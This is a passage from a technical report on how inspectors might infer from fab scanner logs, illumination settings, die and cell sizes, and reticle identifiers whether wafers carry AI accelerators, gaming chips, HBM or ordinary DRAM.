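| AMD MI300 base die | accelerator part | TSMC N6 | about 370 mm² | 2 | 1 |
| GB205 | gaming card | TSMC 4N | 263 mm² | 3 | 2 |
| AMD MI300X compute die | accelerator part | not stated | at most about 185 mm² (derived) | 4 or more | 2 or more |
| Phone processor | invented example | any | 100 mm² | 8 | 6 |
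| MinerVa's mining chip | cryptocurrency mining | SMIC 7 nm | 19.3 mm² | 44 | 35 |

The phone processor is the invented one from the earlier example because phone makers don't usually publish die areas. Some network switches and server processors are also very large, but their makers seldom publish areas either.

Dividing the field's area by the die's area gives only an upper limit on how many dies the field can hold, because the dies also have to fit side by side. Two GB203s total 756 mm², less than the field's area. But if the GB203 were square, each side would be 19.4 mm, and two in a row would need 38.9 mm in a field only 33 mm long. The fab would have to print them one at a time, in a cell less than half the maximum size.

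The largest dies can vary little in shape because they must fit within the scanner's 26 mm by 33 mm exposure field. A die with the H100's area of 814 mm² must be between 24.7 and 26 mm wide and between 31.3 and 33 mm long, so its outline is nearly the same as the field's.

A fab also wants to nearly fill the field when it makes small dies, because this reduces the number of exposures per wafer. Cells close to the maximum size, which an inspector looking for accelerators would care about most, are therefore the most ambiguous. A 20 by 20 mm cell is easier to interpret because a fab making small dies could have fitted more of them into each exposure, so the cell probably holds one medium-sized die.

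Newer accelerators still use the whole field. Nvidia describes its data-centre Blackwell processors as two dies, each as large as the reticle allows, joined in one package. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that their successor, Rubin, also has two dies of around 800 mm² each. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reports that Rubin was moving into mass production in April and that foundry plans for the next version still had two dies. Nellis's *ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools* reports that Google and others also design data-centre chips up to the reticle limit. It therefore makes sense for an inspector to look for very large dies, without assuming that every one is an accelerator.

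### A full field with a gaming chip in it

The GB202 is the clearest example of a false alarm. It is made on the same process as the H100 and is only 8 percent smaller. It also has more transistors (92.2 billion compared with 80 billion), so counting transistors wouldn't correct the mistake.

The H100 lacks the ray-tracing cores and video encoder that the GB202 uses for games. Nvidia lists the RTX 5090, the gaming card built on the GB202, at a peak of 838 trillion operations per second in dense 8-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI. Its preliminary figure for the fastest H100 is 2,000 trillion. The gaming card's peak is therefore about 42 percent of the H100's, although its die has 92 percent of the area.

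Nvidia also sells the same GB202 die in professional workstation cards with up to 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090 has. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* reports that the professional RTX PRO 6000 has 188 of the die's 192 processor blocks switched on, while the RTX 5090 has 170. Nvidia can choose between these products after the wafer has left the scanner, based on which blocks work and what it wants to sell, so even a perfect record of every reticle and exposure couldn't show which card a die would end up in.

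Product names are no more helpful. Nvidia uses the name "Blackwell" for both the GB202 and its data-centre accelerators, so a job file called "Blackwell" could be for either.

Even so, cell size can separate the GB202 from the H100 if the inspector knows the exact dimensions of both. Scanners position fields very precisely, and a fab can't fit an 814 mm² H100 into a cell made for a 750 mm² GB202. It could print a GB202 in an H100-sized cell with wide streets, but this would waste about 8 percent of the wafer. A genuine cell size therefore gives only the maximum size of the die.

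An exact match in both directions with a known accelerator's cell would be strong evidence if the fab had no reason to imitate that cell. This comparison would work only for designs that someone has already measured, so it would miss a new accelerator.

### Accelerators assembled from small dies

AMD's MI300X causes the opposite error. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes a package with up to eight compute dies stacked on four base dies, surrounded by eight stacks of HBM. No die in the package comes close to filling the exposure field.

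SemiAnalysis gives the area of each MI300X base die as about 370 mm². If the eight compute dies are spread evenly, two sit on each base die. Provided they don't overhang it, each can be at most about 185 mm², the limit given in the table. A field could hold four dies of that size if their shape allowed, and more if they are smaller. A field of eight dies might therefore contain eight phone processors or all the compute dies for one MI300X.

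The base die is also easy to overlook because TSMC makes it on N6, a 7 nm-class process, so an inspector who examined only 5 nm and 3 nm wafers would miss it. It holds the HBM controllers, a large cache, and the connections between the other dies. Its area is very close to those of two gaming chips, the 378 mm² GB203 and the 356.5 mm² chip in AMD's RX 9070. An inspector could distinguish the base die from the GB203 by process, but not by size alone.

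SemiAnalysis adds that every version of the MI300 uses the same base die. HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Architecture Deep Dive Reveal* explains that in the MI300A, three CPU dies replace two of the MI300X's compute dies. So an inspector who correctly identified a base-die wafer still couldn't tell how many compute dies would go on top of it.

Manufacturers have a strong reason to use small dies, because large ones are more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and any one of them ruins the die:

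fraction of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 82 percent of 100 mm² dies would have no defects, but only 20 percent of 814 mm² dies would. Real losses are smaller because designers include spare blocks. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks and the fastest version uses 132, which means many dies with a defect can still be sold.

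The argument is especially relevant to SMIC. Patel and colleagues report rumours that its yields are poor on advanced chips, particularly large ones for high-performance computing. A manufacturer with such yields would gain a lot by splitting an accelerator into smaller dies. An inspector should therefore expect small accelerator dies from a low-yield process even if the manufacturer isn't trying to hide anything.

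Area isn't a good measure of a die's computing power either. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD's MI355X has nearly twice the throughput of its predecessor in the same die area. Each compute die has 32 active units instead of 38, but each unit does twice as many 8-bit operations per clock cycle.

Small dies also make accelerators harder to count. An inspector who knows that a wafer has produced 60 good H100 dies can expect up to 60 accelerators. But 400 good MI300X compute dies make only 50 accelerators, and AMD also needs 200 base dies from different wafers to assemble them.

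No size threshold catches every accelerator without also flagging gaming chips. A threshold of 600 mm² would flag the H100 and Rubin, but also the GB202 and AD102, and it would miss every die in the MI300X. Lowering it to 150 mm² would add the MI300's base die and flag every gaming chip in the table. It might still miss the MI300's compute dies, because 185 mm² is only an upper limit on their size.

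### Counting layers

The number of metal layers might help narrow down the product type. A chip that draws hundreds of watts needs wide, thick wires to deliver the current, and may need more upper metal layers than a phone processor. Any extra layers should appear among the coarse DUV exposures near the end of the logs.

But this argument is little help in separating accelerators from large gaming chips. Nvidia lists maximum power of up to 700 watts for the H100 and 575 watts for the RTX 5090, so both need heavy wiring. Ahmad and Wagner compared phone processors and found that upper wiring also varies between products of the same kind. TechInsights' analysis of the MI300X covers its wiring stack, so laboratories can supply the layer count for a known accelerator. There seems to be no published comparison across many accelerators, gaming chips and phone chips. Without one, an inspector can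 use the number of metal layers to check whether two wafers might carry the same design, but not to decide what the design is for.

Stacking could leave a more distinctive trace. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD and TSMC attach the MI300's upper dies by hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts on one die directly to copper contacts on another. The fab has to pattern those contacts and the connections that run through the silicon of a stacked die, so a wafer of these dies should have exposures that an ordinary chip doesn't need.

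An inspector who could identify those exposures would know that the dies were meant for stacking. For a field of small dies, that would make an ordinary phone processor less likely. Stacking wouldn't prove that the dies were accelerator parts, because the MI300A's three processor dies also sit on top of a base die. Some of this work may happen in a packaging plant, so the fab's scanner records would not include it.

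### Half-size fields

The mirrors in High-NA scanners require a half-size field, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE*. This field measures 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm², so an H100-sized die doesn't fit. A 378 mm² die fits only if its shorter side is at most 16.5 mm, so a square one, at 19.4 mm per side, is too wide.

According to a joint announcement by ASML and Intel (ASML, 2026), chipmakers can get round this either by designing the chip to fit within today's 6-inch reticles or by stitching, which prints the two halves of a large pattern in separate exposures and joins them on the wafer.

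The two methods should look different in a log. If the fab prints a High-NA layer with one reticle and doesn't stitch, every complete die must fit within 429 mm². That would rule out a single die the size of an H100, GB202 or AD102, which the cell size on an ordinary scanner couldn't rule out. A stitched die normally needs two reticles for the layer, one for each half, and the scanner would print them in neighbouring positions across the wafer. Two reticles could also belong to two unrelated small dies on the same wafer. The positions and image sizes might distinguish these cases, because joined halves have to meet or overlap, while separate dies have a street between them. These predictions come from the geometry, and nobody appears to have tested them on production logs.

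ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses high-NA machines in volume production for some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel uses them only for certain layers of its 18A process and has qualified the same layers on standard EUV scanners too.

Two wafers of the same laptop chip can therefore have different records. If the fab normally uses a field longer than 16.5 mm, the High-NA wafer will have more exposures on that layer. It will also have a different reticle, because the two kinds of scanner shrink the pattern by different amounts. Matching sets of reticles would still show that two wafers carried the same design, but a single mismatch might mean only that they were exposed on different scanners.

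TSMC intends to start using High-NA for volume production in 2030, according to ASML (2026). Nellis reports that the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix are both aiming for 2028, so a High-NA scanner in a fab won't necessarily mean that the fab makes processors.

Larger reticles would remove the half-field limit. The pattern on a standard reticle can be up to 132 mm long, which an eightfold reduction shrinks to 16.5 mm. A 6 by 12 inch reticle would have room for a pattern twice as long, 264 mm, which would shrink to 33 mm. This would restore the full 26 by 33 mm field, so an H100-sized die could again be printed in one exposure.

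In September 2026, ASML and TSMC launched an industry initiative for the larger reticle format, aiming for a pilot line by 2031 and production-ready scanners by 2033. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*, says the 2031 target also includes starting to qualify production lines and suppliers. ASML (2026) announced that Samsung has joined the initiative. Intel says it has promoted large reticles for more than three years. Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, told Nellis that the larger reticles could raise scanner productivity by 40 percent.

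Reticle carriers and loading equipment also have to change. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2024) proposed a standard for a carrier to transport and store 6 by 12 inch reticles, and noted that the standard for the reticle was still in development. The form set a target of June 2025 for approving the carrier standard. These carriers would look different from today's, so an inspector could spot them without opening a recipe.

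If the companies keep to these dates, TSMC will use High-NA with half-size fields for about three years. During that time, any accelerator die over 429 mm² that has High-NA layers will need stitching, which should make it easier to recognise. From about 2033, larger reticles could make a single large die and a group of small ones look alike again.

### Testing a declared die size

A cell size is more useful to an inspector if the fab has first declared what it makes. Suppose it declares that a wafer carries only the 10 mm square phone processors from the earlier example, with 0.1 mm streets. The cell should measure a multiple of 10.1 mm in each direction. A logged cell of 25.6 by 32.0 mm doesn't fit that declaration, because two dies across would leave more than 5 mm of unused silicon in every field, which no fab would accept without a reason.

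That mismatch doesn't prove that the wafer carries accelerators. The cell would fit one die of 25.5 by 31.9 mm (about 813 mm²) or six dies of 12.7 by 10.6 mm (about 134 mm² each) equally well. If the fab had declared six phone processors of that smaller size, the cell would have matched. The inspector could ask to measure a finished phone chip, or compare the declaration with the settings of the machine that tests the dies.

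A smaller cell allows a firmer conclusion. If the log shows a 13 by 16 mm cell and no stitching, the dies can't be H100s, however the fab divides the cell. They could still be compute dies for an accelerator like the MI300X.

Somebody has to look at the circuits to find out what they do, because the recipe contains only the size of the rectangle around them. The annotated photograph in *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory*, from Tom's Hardware, shows the cache in the middle of the die with the 12 graphics clusters around it. That arrangement is in the pattern on the reticle.

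## Memory wafers, and the dies that go into HBM

Memory should be easier to recognise than any particular kind of processor. Most of a DRAM die is one tiny circuit repeated billions of times. Engineers can tune the scanner's light for a repeating pattern in ways that would spoil the irregular wiring of a logic chip, and those settings appear in the recipe.

An inspector who recognised a wafer as DRAM would still want to know whether it was for HBM or ordinary DRAM. AI accelerators need HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM dies, while phones, laptops and servers mostly use ordinary DRAM from the same manufacturers.

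### A grid of identical cells

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a bit line. Word lines turn the transistors on. Bit lines run at right angles to the word lines and carry the charge in and out. The transistors sit on short strips of silicon called active areas, which lie at a slant to both sets of lines.

Memory makers label their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, though Micron uses Greek letters for the last three. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives measurements of 1b dies from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. SK hynix's die has active areas at a pitch of 23.4 nm, word lines at 33.1 nm and bit lines at 37.9 nm, and the other two makers are within 3 percent of these values. The area of one cell is the word-line pitch times the bit-line pitch, 33.1 × 37.9, or about 1,250 nm². The newest die in the comparison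 from the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT has a cell of about 2,000 nm², which Choe matches to 1z, two generations before 1b. An inspector who could recover the word-line and bit-line pitches would have a good idea of the generation.

Recovering them depends on how the fab prints the lines. The table applies the two-pole rule to SK hynix's pitches for a single EUV exposure and for an immersion exposure followed by quadruple patterning. It shows what each method would require but doesn't establish which one SK hynix uses.

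| Lines | Final pitch | Sigma, one EUV exposure | Immersion pitch before quadrupling | Sigma, immersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active areas | 23.4 nm | 0.87 | 93.6 nm | 0.76 |
| Word lines | 33.1 nm | 0.62 | 132.4 nm | 0.54 |
| Bit lines | 37.9 nm | 0.54 | 151.6 nm | 0.47 |

*Improved device overlay by litho aberration tracking with novel target design* (Liu, Hajaj and colleagues, 2020) reports that many critical DRAM layers need "extreme dipole" illumination, which means two poles near the edge of the lens. The table suggests that this need depends on whether the fab doubles or quadruples the lines. CXMT's word lines, at a pitch of 41.7 nm, would need a sigma of 0.86 if doubled, but quadrupled word lines at 1b would need only 0.54, about the same as SMIC's fins. Extreme poles on several layers therefore make DRAM more likely, but their absence doesn't rule it out.

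The angle of the poles may be a better clue. Liu and colleagues found that overlay marks with horizontal or vertical lines tracked the real pattern poorly on these layers, and that marks with tilted lines tracked it much better. The two poles must sit along an axis perpendicular to the lines they print, so slanted active areas need a slanted pair. Logic wires normally run horizontally or vertically, so a logic fab has little reason to rotate the poles.

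The capacitors should produce an even more recognisable setting. Makers pack them in staggered rows, like the cells of a honeycomb. Holes arranged this way line up in three directions, 60 degrees apart, and each direction needs its own pair of poles, for six in total. *EUV contact-hole local CD uniformity optimization for DRAM storage node application* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2018) describes six-pole light as the traditional choice for such arrays on DUV scanners and proposes a modified six-pole shape for EUV. Contacts on a logic chip don't repeat like this across the die, so six poles are probably the clearest sign of memory in a recipe. Nobody appears to have tested this on production records.

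Other DRAM layers are much less regular. The circuits around the array, which read the cells and drive the word lines, have meandering wires. According to SemiWiki, the widest pitch in such a layer is about 1.4 to 2 times the narrowest. For pitches of 44 and 66 nm, only 10 percent of the lens opening on a standard EUV scanner suits both pitches at the centre of the field, and none of it suits both across the full width. The fab might need a compromise setting or two exposures, and either could make the layer look like a logic layer.

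### Few fine layers, many dies

Choe counts five to seven metal layers on the 1b dies, plus one that reroutes connections for packaging. SMIC's N+3 phone processor has at least eleven. A DRAM wafer should therefore have a shorter run of wiring exposures at the end of its log than a logic wafer.

It also has many dies in each field. SK hynix's 16-gigabit (Gb) 1b die measures 6.47 by 5.87 mm. With 0.1 mm streets, four fit across the field and five along it, in a cell of 23.9 by 32.9 mm. An inspector who doesn't know the die count could mistake that cell for a single die of about 779 mm², between Nvidia's GB202 and H100 in size. The illumination settings would be the best way to catch the mistake.

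DRAM uses EUV sparingly, but the number of EUV exposures is rising. Dassen expects the average to rise from five in 2025 to between seven and ten in 2030. TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* reports that SK hynix uses one EUV layer at 1a, four at 1b and at least five at 1c. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix expands EUV in 1c DRAM* reports more than five at 1c.

TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* instead reports EUV at two levels of a 1a die, the first metal layer and the pads under the capacitors. *Application of resolution enhancement techniques at high NA EUV* (Armeanu, Malankin and colleagues, 2023) treats the pads and the wiring around the array as one layer, which the industry hopes to print in a single EUV exposure where immersion would need three masks. One exposure could have made both levels on the 1a die, so the two accounts may still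 be compatible.

*Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (Chen, 2026) estimates that only about ten DRAM layers are too fine for a single DUV exposure, while advanced logic has many more. This difference helps identify the wafer that had five EUV exposures and could have been either N6 logic or DRAM. Six-pole light, slanted poles and few wiring layers would also point to DRAM.

### Flash memory grows upward

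3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, fits more memory cells into a given area by stacking them vertically. The fab deposits hundreds of alternating films, etches holes through the whole stack, and builds a memory cell wherever a hole passes through a control layer. *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026) lists chips with 218 to 321 layers in volume production, and a 332-layer chip from Kioxia and Sandisk whose production was ramping up.

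The vertical spacing of these layers is mostly 40 to 50 nm in Choe's measurements, but deposition sets it, not the scanner. The holes are about 125 to 132 nm apart along one direction, which an immersion scanner can print easily. SemiWiki reports that the finer bit lines have a half-pitch of 20 nm and are made by self-aligned double patterning, so the scanner prints lines at an 80 nm pitch.

A fab can add a hundred layers without making any of these patterns finer, so scanner settings are almost no help in judging how advanced a flash chip is. If a fab builds the stack in sections and etches each one separately, an analyst might be able to count the sections from the log. Deposition and etching records would be far more useful. SemiAnalysis' *Lithography Intensity and Long Term* puts lithography at 10 to 12 percent of the cost of the NAND process, the lowest share among the main chip types.

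Telling flash from DRAM is easier. Graphien argues that flash makers will never need EUV, so any EUV exposure makes flash very unlikely. If there is no EUV exposure, the inspector should be more careful about treating six-pole light as a sign of DRAM, because flash makers also stagger their holes. Some flash makers also put the control circuits on a separate wafer and bond it to the memory array. On its own, that wafer could easily be mistaken for logic made on an older process.

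### The same cells in a larger die

Identifying a wafer's DRAM generation doesn't show whether its dies are for HBM, because HBM and ordinary DRAM have nearly the same cells and can be made on the same process. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025) lists SK hynix's 1b process for both HBM3E and HBM4, the two latest generations, and SK hynix's ordinary 16 Gb die in Choe's comparison is also 1b. TechInsights found the next process, 1c, in an ordinary DDR5 laptop module, and its *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* links 1c to future HBM.

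The number of EUV exposures also doesn't help distinguish HBM dies from standard DRAM dies. In Insider Monkey's *ASML Holding N.V. (NASDAQ:ASML) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), ASML's Christophe Fouquet says HBM doesn't dramatically change the number of EUV layers because "the device itself is very similar". An HBM die has more logic relative to its memory array, which makes the die larger.

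Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports Micron's total of more than 12,000 mm² of silicon for a typical GPU with eight HBM4 stacks. With 12 DRAM dies in each stack, the memory can exceed eight times the area of the GPU. Including one base die per stack, there are 104 dies, which average roughly 100 to 115 mm² each, depending on whether the total includes the GPU.

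Hsu lists 24 Gb for each HBM4 DRAM die. An ordinary 1b die of that capacity would be about 57 mm² if the area of the 16 Gb die grew by half. The HBM4 die is therefore about twice as large for the same capacity, partly because HBM has to move far more data at once. Micron's HBM3E die has 128 banks, sections of memory that can work separately, and its HBM4 die has 256.

This difference is visible at the scanner, because a larger die needs a different field layout. As with processors, the inspector also needs the die count, because the cell that holds 20 ordinary SK hynix dies could instead hold six dies of about 11.8 by 10.9 mm. Each would fit within the 12.8 by 11 mm outline that ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives for an HBM4 stack.

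Comparisons also have to stay within one generation. CXMT's first-generation die holds only 8 Gb but has an area of 79 mm², because its cells are more than three times as large as those at 1b.

### Holes through the silicon

Makers connect the dies in a stack with through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that run vertically through the die. SK hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs.

According to Hsu, every HBM supplier makes TSVs by the "via-middle" method, in which the fab builds the transistors, then etches deep holes, fills them with copper and adds the metal wiring above. The fab has to pattern the holes before etching them, so TSVs should add at least one exposure partway through the process, which ordinary single-die DRAM doesn't need.

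That exposure should look coarse, because the holes are far larger than a memory cell, and an older DUV machine could print it. The dose may be high, since the resist has to be thick enough to survive a deep etch. Both predictions are inferred from the process, and there seem to be no published recipes to check them against. An inspector would be more likely to find the exposure by comparing two wafers from the same fab than by looking for a particular setting. If their first few dozen layers match but one wafer then has an extra coarse layer of holes before the wiring, that wafer is probably meant for stacking.

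Makers also use TSVs to stack ordinary DRAM for some servers, so stacking doesn't always mean HBM. Die size should help separate the two. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* notes that the top die in an HBM stack doesn't need TSVs because it has no die above it. A maker could therefore skip the TSV step for one DRAM die in 12.

Tom's Hardware's *ASML launches revolutionary lithography scanner for advanced 3D packaging* describes the XT:260, a scanner for TSVs, bonding structures and the wiring that reroutes connections. Its resolution is 400 nm, and its speed is quoted at a dose of 340 mJ/cm², more than five times the highest EUV doses in the published experiments. If a maker printed TSVs on such a machine and classed it as packaging equipment, an inspector who asked only for the memory fab's scanner logs would miss the best evidence of HBM.

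After the wiring, the maker completes Hsu's sequence by adding solder bumps, attaching the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinding its back until the copper shows, adding bumps to that side, and stacking the dies. Some of these steps need their own patterning, but none uses the scanners that printed the memory cells.

### A base die from another fab

Each HBM stack sits on a base die, which handles communication between the memory and the processor. This die comes from a different wafer than the memory dies, and sometimes from a different company. The table gives Hsu's 2025 account of the standard versions.

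| HBM maker | DRAM process, HBM3E | DRAM process, HBM4 | Base die, HBM4 | Base die, HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 1b | 1b | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, 12 nm |
| Samsung | 1a | 1c | Samsung, 4 nm | Samsung, node not given |
| Micron | 1β | 1β | Micron's own fab | TSMC, 4 nm |

The base dies for one generation of HBM can therefore have very different scanner records. A wafer made on a 12 nm process needs no EUV, while the record for a 4 nm wafer should look much like that for a wafer of phone processors. The die can't be much larger than the stack's 141 mm² outline, which is also a plausible size for a phone chip. TSVs would be the clearest difference, as they were for the stacked parts of AMD's MI300.

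Hsu expects custom base dies to take over some of the processor's computing functions as well as pass data along, and lists TSMC's 3 nm process for SK hynix's custom HBM4E. An inspector might classify these dies as memory components or phone chips, even though they would carry part of the accelerator's logic.

### Where the processor and memory meet

A finished HBM stack goes into the same package as the processor. SemiAnalysis explains that an HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor beside it, too many for a circuit board or an ordinary package base. The packaging company therefore mounts both on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with very dense wiring.

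By then the scanners have long finished with both dies. Neither the memory fab's logs nor the logic fab's logs show which memory will be paired with which processor. An inspector trying to separate an H100 from a GB202 therefore can't get the type of memory from these logs, although it is one of the clearest differences between the two. The H100 uses HBM, while the RTX 5090 version of the GB202 uses GDDR7, graphics memory that sits outside the package. The memory interface is part of the pattern on the reticle, so a laboratory could recognise it on a finished die, but a scanner recipe has no entry for it.

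Packaging records could supply the missing connection if they listed which processor dies and memory stacks went into each package. SK hynix tests every stack before it goes into a package, so its test records should identify HBM directly. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and installation. They consider this feasible because only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need.

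The number of memory wafers can still limit how many accelerators a country or company could have made. An accelerator with eight 12-high HBM stacks needs 96 DRAM dies. At 110 mm² per die, a 300 mm wafer holds at most about 640 dies, enough for fewer than seven accelerators. A memory maker that used 10,000 such wafers for HBM in a month could therefore supply at most about 67,000 accelerators, and fewer after losses to defects and unused space at the wafer's edge.

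This calculation works whether the processor is one large die or a dozen small ones, so it could detect accelerators that a search for large dies would miss. But the inspector would need to know how many dies are in each stack. TechInsights found eight stacks of only eight DRAM dies each in Nvidia's B200, and with stacks of that height the same number of memory dies would supply 50% more accelerators.

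## What a reticle identifier says and what it hides

A scanner log should contain the identifier of every reticle the scanner used, but it doesn't contain the patterns that distinguish an H100 from a GB202, or HBM from ordinary DRAM. If inspectors knew which product each identifier belonged to, they would have much less need to infer anything from sigma, dose or cell size.

Fabs already track reticles closely, because exposing a wafer with the wrong one wastes the exposure at best. The main standard for this, SEMI's E109, defines how scanners, reticle inspection machines and reticle storage units exchange information with the host, the factory's central computer. SEMI first published it in 2001 and reapproved it in 2023. According to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E109 Standard*, 300 mm fabs require it on equipment that handles reticles, so an inspector could expect to find similar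 records in most modern fabs.

### From mask maker to scanner

A reticle for a DUV scanner starts as a quartz plate coated with chrome. *User-friendly rule-based system and method for automatically generating photomask orders* (Croke, Cahalane and colleagues, 2009) explains that the mask maker draws the pattern on the plate with an electron beam or laser and etches away the unwanted chrome. The barcode can be part of the same chrome. *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, a product page from the mask maker Photronics, describes a process that leaves the barcode and titles in high-contrast chrome, which would make the barcodes much harder to swap than stickers.

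Reticles travel in sealed boxes called pods. *Scheduling a Real-World Photolithography Area With Constraint Programming* (Deenen, Nuijten and Akcay, 2023) describes a fab where each pod holds several reticles. Pods have their own identifiers, so a record of pod movements doesn't show which reticle a scanner used.

Between exposures, the reticle waits in an automated storage unit called a stocker. Stockers need to be large because a single fab has thousands of active reticles, according to *Productivity improvement through automated operation of reticle defect inspection tools* (Holfeld, Wagner and colleagues, 2013).

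The functions that SEMI and PDF Solutions list for E109 suggest roughly this sequence when a reticle reaches a scanner:

1. A transport vehicle or an operator places the pod on the scanner's load port, and the host verifies the pod's identifier.
2. The host checks which slots in the pod contain reticles.
3. The scanner moves the reticle into its internal library, and the host verifies the reticle's own identifier.
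4. The scanner reports that the host has allocated the reticle to a particular batch of wafers.
5. The equipment updates the reticle's usage record and reports where the reticle is.

The fourth step matters most to an inspector because it links a reticle to a batch of wafers in both the host's and the scanner's records. Someone who wanted to hide the link would have to alter both sets of records.

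The verification in the third step only compares two strings of characters. According to UCSB Nanofab's *ASML 5500*, if a user mistypes the identifier in a job, the university's stepper reports "Reticle Not Present" and the user has to abort the batch, even if the right plate is inside. A wrong plate with the expected barcode would presumably pass, so someone has to check the plate itself to confirm what it is.

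### The usage history

Fabs keep a history of each reticle because a single defect on it can appear on many dies, as KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* points out. Under E109, equipment reports whether each reticle is qualified for production, along with its particle inspections and usage.

*Reticle management system* (Wiesler and Mariano, 2006), a patent for a system of stockers and databases, shows in more detail what such a history can contain. The database records where the reticle is, which carrier it is in, and when it entered use. It also counts how often the reticle has been retrieved, stored, cleaned and inspected, and sets a maximum number of uses between cleanings, but none of these entries identifies a product.

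An inspector could still use the history to look for missing scanner logs. Suppose it shows that a reticle was used on 1,600 batches of 25 wafers, or 40,000 wafers, but the fab's disclosed logs account for only 28,000. The other 12,000 might have gone through a scanner whose logs the inspector never received. The inspector would first have to find out what the fab counts as a use, because a counter might record exposures, batches or trips out of the stocker. The fab also controls both sets of records, so this check would catch only a fab that had falsified one set without altering the other to match.

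### What the code contains

SEMI's standards for marking reticles specify the shape and position of a square, machine-readable symbol but leave the content and format of the information inside it to the user. T11 covers conventional reticles (SEMI, 2002), and T16 covers EUV reticles (SEMI, 2005).

ASML's reticle design manual, *Product Documentation*, allows a "user defined code" of up to 12 characters, using digits, capital letters and a few symbols. A fab could easily encode the customer, product, layer and revision in it, but could also use a random string.

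Organisations that serve many outside users have published some of their conventions. The MEMS and Nanotechnology Exchange, a fabrication service for microscopic devices, asks for a name for the mask set, followed by the layer or structure. One of its examples, "R0555 PSG0 Dimple", begins with a run number, which the service says lets the user remain anonymous. Another, "CNRI Device-2 Poly2-2", apparently contains an organisation's initials, a device name and a layer, with the final 2 marking the second mask for that layer. Both names follow the same rules, but an outsider could learn a lot from the second and very little about the owner from the first.

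UCSB Nanofab's *ASML 5500 Mask Making Guidelines* advises users to keep the reticle identifier simple because they will have to type it into the job, and gives the example "DEMISJAN2020". That looks like a person's name followed by a month and year, with no mention of the layer.

Foundries also number their layers. The *Mask Layer Numbering* table in GlobalFoundries' public design kit for its 180 nm process, GF180MCU, assigns 60 to the layer that forms the transistor gates, 75 to the contacts and 80 to the first metal layer. The numbers don't run strictly in order, and some contain letters, such as 9E for the fifth metal layer. If a barcode included one of these numbers, an inspector with the table could identify the layer, but the table doesn't show whether GlobalFoundries puts them in its barcodes.

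None of these examples states the process node. Leading-edge fabs don't seem to have published their conventions, so inspectors should expect codes they can't interpret without the fab's help.

Even an opaque code must be unique for an inspector to rely on it, and older software can make different codes look identical. ASML offers an option for 24-character codes, but according to the manual, older software cuts them to 12. Two revisions of a reticle labelled "K7Q2-0815-M0-A" and "K7Q2-0815-M0-B" (invented codes) would both appear as "K7Q2-0815-M0" on an older machine, so an inspector would think the fab had used one reticle throughout.

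A reticle can also carry more text than the log records. ASML reserves two areas, each 25 by 8 mm, for human-readable text, and a fab might put a product name there. Some reticles have both an ordinary barcode and a QR code, and the scanner then uses the ordinary barcode. An inspector who scanned the QR code by hand might get a string that never appears in the logs.

### Two products with unreadable labels

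Suppose an inspector has the records of four batches from a fab that uses random four-character codes. To keep the example small, each wafer gets only five exposures.

| Exposure | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7F2K | 7F2K | 7F2K | 7F2K |
| 2 | A91X | A91X | M30T | M30T |
| 3 | C44P | C44P | Q18D | Q18D |
| 4 | J07R | W62B | E55N | E55N |
| 5 | H83V | H83V | Z29L | Z29L |

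Batches 3 and 4 used the same five reticles, so they carry the same printed design. Batches 1 and 2 used the same reticles except at the fourth exposure. The reticle 7F2K appears in every batch, so it can't be used to tell the products apart. It might print only alignment marks, which different designs can share.

A simple score makes the comparison systematic:

overlap = reticles used by both batches / reticles used by at least one of them

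Batches 1 and 2 have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. Batches 1 and 3 have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, which falls to zero if the inspector leaves out 7F2K. The fab therefore seems to be making two products. In a real process with 80 reticles, two batches that differed on only one layer would have an overlap of 79/81, or about 0.98.

Counting identifiers is a less reliable way to count products. Dividing the table's ten identifiers by its five exposures correctly gives two products, but only because the extra reticle on the fourth layer happens to offset the shared one on the first.

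The fourth exposure has several possible explanations. J07R and W62B could be duplicates, which a fab buys so that two scanners can print the same layer at once. They could also have slightly different patterns for different machines. Croke and colleagues note that a layer may need more than one mask because production lines use different equipment. W62B might instead be a corrected version of J07R or a replacement for it.

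The dates should narrow this down. If the fab keeps switching between J07R and W62B, they are probably duplicates or versions for different machines. If J07R stops appearing shortly after W62B arrives, W62B is more likely a revision or a replacement. The usage history could then help tell which, because a fab would normally replace a worn reticle after heavy use but might revise a new one after a few batches.

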